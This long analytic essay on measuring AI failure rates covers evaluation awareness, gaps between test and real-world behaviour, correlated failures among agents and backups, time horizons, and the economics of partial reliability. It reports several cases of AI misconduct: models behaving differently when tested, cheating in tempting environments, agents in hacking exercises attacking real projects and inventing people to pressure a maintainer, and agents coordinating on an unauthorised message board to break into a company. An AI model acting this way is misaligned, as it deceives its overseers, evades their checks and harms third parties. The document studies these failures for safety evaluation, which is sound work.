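Christiano distinguishes two kinds of failure that new situations can cause. A failure is benign if the system can't handle the situation and performs badly, and malign if the system stays competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. If a driving program that has never encountered a flood drives into one, the failure is benign in this sense, even if people drown. Suppose developers train a bookkeeping program to satisfy auditors, and it learns to aim for their approval rather than for accurate books. If it then hides losses whenever an audit looks unlikely, that failure is malign.

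A flooded road is just as dangerous when testers are watching, so testing on a random sample of roads will reveal failures on flooded roads about as often as they occur in use. But the bookkeeping program's failures depend on whether anyone is checking, so it might keep perfect books throughout a test and start hiding losses afterwards.

Bayes's theorem shows what this does to the evidence. After $n$ clean tests,

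$$\frac{P(\text{malign} \mid \text{clean})}{P(\text{not malign} \mid \text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{malign})}{P(\text{not malign})} \times \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{malign})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{not malign})}$$

If a benign system and a malign one would both pass every test, a million clean tests don't change the odds that the system is malign. If the malign system recognises only some of the tests, the tests it doesn't recognise still count as evidence. Three million clean tests would normally support an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. If the system recognised 99% of them and behaved well whenever it did, only 30,000 would count, and the bound would be one in 10,000.

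Christiano thought that malign failures were less likely than benign ones and perhaps easier to rule out. He argued that a network becomes competent only by being useful in training, so any parts that could skilfully pursue an unintended goal must already be active on training data. Researchers who could interpret the network might find those parts by studying it on that data, before any failure. He also accepted that the boundary between malign and benign failures is blurred, because a system that slightly misjudges what people want can do harm by competently pursuing the wrong goal.

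### Can models tell when they are in a test?

Williams and colleagues compared transcripts of GPT-5.2 from conventional tests with transcripts of its real conversations. They prompted separate copies of the model to identify the test transcripts, and used automated monitors to check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized a test.

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
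| A separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how people oversee or grade it | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row measures whether a model can tell that it is being tested when someone asks. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, made this easy. The model seldom mentioned being tested unprompted. The second row covers only alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

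Models appear to be recognising tests more often. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that this recognition increased with further training. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe a similar trend. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

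A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against treating silence as evidence that a model is unaware. To get round this, Anthropic looks at the network's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's automated investigators judged that test recognition had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, nobody can use the 43% to correct a measured failure rate.

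### Which way the error goes

A model might behave well because it is in a test, which would make the measured failure rate too low. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might also behave badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences, which would make the rate too high.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six OpenAI models respected warnings that they came across during long tasks, and compared the results with similar situations in real use. All six failed more often in the test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and says that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant.

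The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose substantially raised success and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. Test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

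A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found a large effect in the other direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut this to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line cut the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single environment for this comparison, and calls the results very tentative. The results suggest that a correction measured on one version may be useless for the next.

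Other evidence points to small effects. Anthropic judged that test recognition had only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. This gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it seems to be under observation and when it does not. These results are reassuring for a developer who wants to know whether a model fails on 5% of requests or 10%, but they cannot support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, because a gap far too small for such a study to detect could still account for every failure.

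### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

Some failures in testing reach the outside world. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026, using seven models and two simulated computer networks. It gave the models live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs.

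| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

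The runs prove that these models can do such things without being asked, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the models do them. Nine runs in 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. They weren't, because one agent left messages and accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent. Under the correction that Kaur applies to families of test prompts, even a correlation of 0.1 between runs would make the 43 equivalent to about eight independent ones.

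The clean results for the other five models are weak evidence of low failure rates. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs rule out only failure rates above 28%.

To estimate a rate for ordinary use, we would also need to know how often similar conditions arise there. Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent run in 100,000 combines open internet access, no filters and a goal that seems unreachable by permitted means, and that a fifth of those runs go wrong. A service with a million runs a day would then have two such incidents a day. If the conditions arose in only one run in a billion, the service would have one incident about every 14 years. AISI measured only how often runs go wrong under such conditions. It had no runs under ordinary conditions, so its results put no upper limit on the rate there.

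The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents believed the scenario was fictional. If they did, the rate could be lower when the stakes are plainly real. The incidents also don't fit neatly into Christiano's categories, because the agents were competent and deceptive while pursuing the goal that AISI had set them.

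### Rates that carried over

Failure rates measured in one place or version often hold in another. Waymo's reductions in injury crashes have stayed similar as it has expanded to new cities. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates of bad behaviour over three releases of OpenAI's models. However, some behaviours are always far more common than others, so a forecast that captured only those differences would also correlate well.

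A test with old conversations is more informative. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often models released about two years later would misbehave. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. People's use of chatbots must have changed considerably in those two years, yet using the older conversations made the predictions only moderately worse.

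WildChat was less useful for choosing between models. In 64% of comparisons, it correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. The study left out business users and conversations with attached files, so it doesn't show that the rates would hold for either.

These successes are consistent with the bound on how much a change of inputs can alter the failure rate. The failures involved are fairly common, so an error of a factor of two or three is tolerable and a small share of unfamiliar inputs makes little difference to the rate.

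### Matching rates before and after release

Developers could answer much of this question by checking forecasts against real use at every release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. OpenAI has also started to track the gap between tests and real use for agents. Rarer failures take more testing to check. To have an 80% chance of detecting that failures are twice as common in use as in testing, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs enough tests to expect about 24 failures, and 48 in an equal number of real uses. That takes 240,000 tests and as many real uses if the failure rate in testing is one in 10,000, and 24 million of each if it is one in a million.

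Developers also need tests that models cannot recognise. In simulations of programming work, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses of tools such as file searches, and asked another model to pick out the real transcript from each pair. At first, the second model mistook the simulated transcript for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original code, past tool responses and other help, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. But OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that a newer model can spot flaws in an environment that seemed realistic to the previous one, so developers would have to repeat the check for every model.

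Adding or removing signs of a test, as peralice did, would show how much a system's recognition that it is being tested contributes to any gap between its failure rates in testing and in use. None of these comparisons would expose a malign system that also behaved well in ordinary use while it waited for an opportunity worth taking. Its failure rates before and after release would match until then, so developers would have to find the unintended goal inside the network.

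## Do failures occur independently of one another?

Predicting how a system will do on a long task or with a backup requires knowing both how often it fails and whether its failures come one at a time or in clusters.

Suppose an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. If the steps fail independently, the agent completes $0.99^{100}$ of its tasks, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, it completes 90%. But failures could follow other patterns. At 99% per step, the agent completes 99% of its tasks if all the failures fall in 1% of tasks, where every step goes wrong, and none if every task contains exactly one failure.

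Clustering therefore helps with long tasks, but it makes backups less useful. A backup, such as a second program, another copy of a model or a human reviewer, helps only if it works when the main system fails. Anyone who assumes that failures are independent will usually overestimate the risk of failure in a long task and underestimate the risk that a backup fails along with the main system.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

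The best data on long tasks come from METR, a research non-profit. It gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. Both are measured in human working time, and agents usually finish the tasks faster than a human would.

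Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for these curves. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however much of the task it has already done. This chance is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success decays with task length $t$ as radioactivity does with time:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

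where the half-life $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can ruin the whole, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The model makes a prediction that METR's figures can test. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives

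$$\frac{t}{h} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322$$

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. But METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reports that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard rate implies about three times.

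The discrepancy was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, the model predicts a 6% failure rate, compared with 20% on METR's curve.

Some of this gap may be noise. METR (2026) says the true 50% horizon could be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, and its 95% interval extends down to 1 hour 49 minutes. Even at that lower bound, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, though the 27-minute estimate is uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises with length among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes.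 The 27-minute estimate falls in that range, where a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a lot.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

The gap could also arise because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose, with figures invented to match Opus 4.5, that 30% of tasks are hard for an agent and have a half-life of 20 minutes, while the other 70% are easy and have a half-life of 10 hours. The hazard rate is constant within every task. With $t$ in minutes, the overall success rate is

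$$S(t) = 0.3 \times 2^{-t/20} + 0.7 \times 2^{-t/600}$$

The success rate is 80% on tasks that take 27 minutes and 50% on tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes. Hard tasks lower the success rate among short tasks, and easy tasks raise it among long ones.

The mixture also makes the agent appear to get safer as it works. Its average chance of failing is 1.1% per minute at the start, but 0.14% per minute among the tasks it has not failed after two hours, because by then it has failed on nearly all the hard ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. He also noted that human success rates fall more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. People succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20%. That could be because people recover from mistakes better than AI agents do, or because the data mix people of different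 ability.

Repeated runs confirm that an agent is more likely to fail on some tasks than on others. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only 1.6% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same result every time, while independence would predict about 60%.

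It is harder to say how much differences in difficulty matter for the 80% horizon, because two reasonable analyses of much the same data disagree. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled the spread in difficulty explicitly and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet he got 0.8 minutes instead of 15. METR's side pointed out in reply that its curves already average over easy and hard tasks, and Moss accepted that he had misdescribed the method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for differences in difficulty.

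### Does an agent get more reliable as it goes?

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to Ord's model:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if $\kappa = 1$, falls over time if $\kappa < 1$ and rises if $\kappa > 1$. Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most advanced, and about 0.37 for people. He took this as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, and that people are better at this.

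In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis that the hazard rate is constant. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5. Its two horizons imply a $\kappa$ of about 0.48, closer to the human value, but Hamilton's fit to all of its results gave a value similar to other agents'.

However, a falling curve for the whole set of tasks doesn't show that the hazard rate falls within any of them, as the mixture above illustrates. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves more generally, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's type of curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same curve could come from tasks with constant hazard rates or from tasks with rising ones. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, with a ratio of 0.09. More data of the same kind would not help, because the ambiguity remains even if the curve is known exactly.

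Repeated runs can help show whether hazard rates change within tasks. If a task of length $t$ has a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, an agent completes it with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. It succeeds in both of two independent runs with probability $e^{-2\lambda t}$, which is also its chance of completing a task twice as long with the same hazard rate. This holds for every task, easy or hard, so it holds for the average. If hazard rates are constant, an agent should therefore succeed in both of two runs at a one-hour task about as often as it succeeds in a single run at a two-hour task. If hazard rates rise within tasks, it should complete the two-hour tasks less often than that, and if they fall, more often.

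By the same reasoning, the 50% horizon for completing a task in four runs out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. In an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, which suggests that hazard rates rise.

Zhao's own estimates also suggest a rising hazard rate, but not consistently. In METR's older data, the 95% intervals indicated a rising rate for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had launched at different times. The same comparison in the newer data gave that result for three models out of five. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, the intervals no longer indicated a rising rate for any of the ten leading models. The method also assumes that short and long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard ones. Even a clear rise could mean either that agents' mistakes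 build up as they work or that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

The evidence therefore supports large differences between tasks but leaves open what happens within one. The choice of curve matters to anyone who needs high reliability. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's, although the two fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

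### The same task five times

Two agents with the same success rate can be very different to work with. One might complete each task on 80% of attempts, while another might always complete the same 80% of tasks and never the rest.

| Agent | One run | All five runs succeed | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes every task 80% of the time | 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| Always completes 80% of tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

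The first agent is better if someone can recognise a correct result and is willing to retry. The second is better for a business that processes each case once and can learn which kinds of cases not to give it.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this on two benchmarks for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, they set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so most of the remaining variation came from small differences in how the servers did the calculations.

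Their measure of outcome consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of the five runs in which the agent completed task $t$. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two. An agent that tossed a coin every time would score 0.2 on average. Readers found a mistake in an earlier preprint's version of this calculation, so figures quoted from the preprint may be wrong.

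Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest were not reliably better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score combined outcome consistency with other measures, including how much an agent's actions and costs varied between runs, how well it coped with faults and rewordings, and how well its stated confidence matched its results. Over 24 months of releases, the score rose only slightly, with a moderate rise on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most agents coped well when a tool returned an error, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Newer models were better at judging their own chances of success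 and broke fewer rules. The researchers scored rule-breaking separately because an average would hide rare but serious violations.

Agents do fail less often than they did two years ago, because their accuracy has risen substantially. The researchers designed the measures to be independent of accuracy, and an agent's consistency can even fall as it improves. If an old model always failed a task and a new one completes it four times out of five, the consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0.36. Progress may have been slow partly because newer models sometimes complete tasks that older ones always failed.

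Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and they ran each model in only one software framework per benchmark. They used a language model to judge rule violations, and they chose the measures and weights subjectively. They also warn that fixing the choice of words may make agents look more reliable than they would be at their most accurate settings.

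### Separately written programs

Engineers who want backups to fail independently usually build them separately. Aircraft designers can put redundant computers in different cases with different power supplies, so that one short circuit can't disable them all. In the 1980s, software engineers hoped to get the same protection against design faults by having separate teams write programs from one specification and using a vote among the programs' results to choose each output.

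In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes the experiment, in which 27 versions each processed a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them. If the versions had failed independently, any two would have failed together on about one input in two million. They failed together far more often, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers reached the same conclusion in later experiments. Separate teams can make the same mistake if part of the problem is hard for everyone, or if they all work from the same misleading specification.

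A small share of common failures can cancel most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose that two parts each fail once in 1,000 uses, and the system fails only when both do. If the parts are independent, that happens once in a million uses. Now suppose that a tenth of each part's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply or a misunderstanding in the specification. This is a common-cause failure. With $p$ as the failure rate of each part and $s$ as the share of common-cause failures,

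$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx sp + (1-s)^2p^2 = 10^{-4} + 8.1\times10^{-7}$$

The system fails about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as independence would suggest.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two parts fail together | Three parts fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
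| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With a 10% share, a third part is practically useless. To make the system safer, engineers have to remove the common cause.

Calculating how often two parts fail together requires knowing the share of one part's failures in which the other also fails. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that this share is below 0.1% requires observing about 3,000 failures of the first part with no simultaneous failure of the second. If the first part fails once in 1,000 uses, that takes about three million uses, the same number needed to show directly that both parts fail together less than once in a million uses.

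Butler and Finelli argued that the estimated reliability of redundant aircraft software depends heavily on whether its versions fail independently. Suppose three versions vote on each output, each version has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any input, and one input arrives per second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input during an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

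Testers also can't safely infer independence from never seeing two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that a given pair fails together once in ten billion hours. Suppose the true figure is once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the programs for 100 years would then have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they took this as proof of independence, they would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can detect joint failures among fairly unreliable versions, but no feasible experiment can rule them out among very reliable ones.

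### Language models as backups for each other

Two copies of a language model have the same parameters, so neither is an independent check on the other. Models from different companies might be more independent, but the companies train them on much of the same text and in similar ways.

METR notes that different models' performance on its tasks is correlated. Nguyen and Fithian's preferred statistical model reflects this by giving each task one difficulty shared by all 26 AI systems. It also lets the results of repeated runs of one system on a task be more alike than the shared difficulty would explain, so some failures can be particular to one system.

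Two agent programs, OpenClaw and NanoBot, failed on many of the same prompts in a small comparison. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) tested both on the same 23 prompts in the more detailed part of its study. NanoBot at least partly completed ten prompts, and OpenClaw at least partly completed six of those ten. OpenClaw failed all 13 prompts that NanoBot failed. If the failures had been independent, it would have at least partly completed three or four of them. The sample is tiny, and these programs are the software around a language model, so the overlap could come from using the same model or from some prompts being too hard for either.

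Failing on the same task is also less serious than making the same mistake. Anyone who compares two models' answers will notice a problem if they give different wrong answers, but a shared wrong answer will look more trustworthy because the models agree. The Go programs that lost to the cyclic attack all made the same mistake, even though different teams had built them.

Agents can also fail together because they communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking ability when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

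If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 58% chance of attacking, about 700 would have attacked, so the number alone doesn't prove that they influenced each other. The messages make independence much less plausible. They also mean that the 700 attackers are not 700 separate pieces of evidence about how often such agents misbehave. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,200 agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones under Kaur's correction.

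Plans that use agents to guard other agents, such as the watchdogs in *Safety Cases*, work only if the models rarely misbehave together, and the incident gives reason to doubt that they will. Three agents picked at random from OpenAI's test would all have been attackers about 20% of the time. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often such joint failures happen, but it shows that developers can't assume agents will fail independently just because they intended to keep them apart.

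### Experiments that could settle it

For long tasks, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests building nested versions of a task, such as the first hour of a project, the first two hours and the whole project, and running an agent many times on each. This would separate a change in the hazard rate from differences between tasks. Researchers could also plant a mistake partway through and see how often the agent recovers.

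Developers could test a backup, such as a checker, on known failures of the main system. If the checker catches all of 300 unrelated failures, the rule of three supports an upper bound of 1% on the share it misses. Rare failures take a long time to collect, but a company that already runs the main system may have them in its records. It would have to repeat the test whenever either system changed, and include cases in which the main system tries to persuade the checker.

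These experiments would work at moderate failure rates, but at one failure in a billion uses, nobody can collect enough joint failures to measure. A claim of independence then has to be based on how the parts work, as it is when one of the two channels has a proof.

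## How much value comes before failures become rare?

Making a system's failures rare can take years, so its developer needs to know how much the system is worth in the meantime. Some people expect most of the value to come late, because nobody can leave a system unattended while it still fails occasionally. Others expect the value to grow gradually, because people check and correct the system's work and choose which tasks to give it. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where companies keep detailed records, but those records rarely show whether failures limited the gains.

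### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, argued that value comes late, after failures become rare, in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). A system that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Karpathy calls progress "a march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work as the one before. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo gave him a perfect driverless ride, and he thought the product was close. By his rough count, the Tesla team then got through two or three nines in his five years there, with more to go.

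How many nines a system needs depends on what a failure costs. If a success is worth $b$ and a failure costs $c$, the value model for the invoice program implies that the system breaks even at

$$\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{c}{b}\right)$$

nines. A failure that costs nine times as much as a success is worth requires one nine, and a failure that costs 999 times as much requires three. If a failure costs nothing beyond the lost success, a system with one nine already delivers 90% of the value of a perfect one. Karpathy makes a similar exception for "vibe coding", in which people describe a program to a model and hardly check the result. He puts serious software in the same class as driving, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

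His claim that each nine takes the same amount of work comes from experience, and he offers no measurements for it. It may be optimistic, since test drivers need ten times as many miles to find failures that are ten times as rare. A company can keep up only if its fleet grows as fast or if it finds failures some other way, such as in simulation.

Patel objected that driverless cars spent many of those years learning to perceive the world and to handle unfamiliar situations with some common sense, which language models can already do. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because he still saw many gaps in what the models understand. Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed that software can spread much faster than anything physical. This affects how quickly a reliable product sells but doesn't shorten the time it takes to become reliable.

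### One weak step

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gave a different reason to expect late value. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. In Kremer's model, a product takes $n$ tasks, and its expected output is

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB$$

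where $k$ is capital, $\alpha$ is a number that sets how much capital contributes, and $B$ is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everyone performs perfectly. The important part is the product in the middle. Each $q_i$ is the share of the product's value that survives task $i$ on average. A $q$ of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one product in 20, or one who always does slightly imperfect work, so the theory covers poor quality as well as rare failures. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently.

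Suppose that any mistake makes the product worthless. The table gives the share of products that come out right.

| Failure rate per task | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically none |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

For a job of $n$ tasks, most of the gain comes as the failure rate per task falls past about $1/n$. An extra nine of reliability adds almost no value before that point and very little well after it. The O-ring theory therefore predicts a late jump in value for long jobs, but for a job of ten tasks the jump comes at a reliability of 90% to 99% per task, which is easy to reach.

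Making one task more reliable also adds more value when the other tasks are reliable. If the other nine tasks in a ten-task job always succeed, raising the last one's success rate from 90% to 100% adds ten percentage points to the share of good products. If the other nine each succeed 90% of the time, the same improvement adds about four points.

Economists have recently applied this to AI. In the model in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the rest and does them better. A firm may then do best to automate several tasks together or none, so adoption can jump even when the machines improve smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs whose steps follow one another and finds that returns do not always rise steadily as AI improves.

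But the theory matters much less if someone can catch a mistake before the next task begins. Kremer himself gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. If a product requires ten tasks, each with a 10% chance of failure, and nobody checks until the end, each good product takes about 29 tasks' worth of work, counting the spoiled products. If workers notice each failure at once and can redo that task alone, it takes about 11, plus the checking.

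Some jobs may not follow the O-ring pattern. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones supposes that the economy also contains "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent one. An unreliable but cheap system would be valuable in such a job from the start.

### A company that doubled its output

Programmers started using AI assistants long before the assistants were reliable. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million contributions by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

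The wide use of AI tools shows that programmers expect to benefit from them, but programmers can be wrong. Salman and colleagues summarise a randomised trial by METR in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The programmers expected AI tools from early 2025 to speed them up, but they took 19% longer when they used the tools. A later METR study suggested that newer tools speed programmers up, but its estimates were too unreliable to determine by how much.

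Better evidence for gradual value comes from a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before someone merges them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

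| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but not all of that came from AI. The main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46 times, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Other methods put the average gain after adoption between 14% and 42%, and the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

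Developers did not seem to be inflating the number of pull requests, since the median one grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat even though people were checking less, which is encouraging. About 11% of pull requests had no human review before the target, and about 32% had none afterward. Volume also grew 3.1 times, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold.

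This may be because the AI's changes were about as good as the developers' own, because the automated reviewers caught the bad ones, or because the defects had not surfaced yet. He and colleagues found that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold while pull requests overall rose 1.8-fold, but they could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new. Their data also leave out service outages and the cost of maintaining the code later. The data rule out a sudden drop in quality, but not a gradual one.

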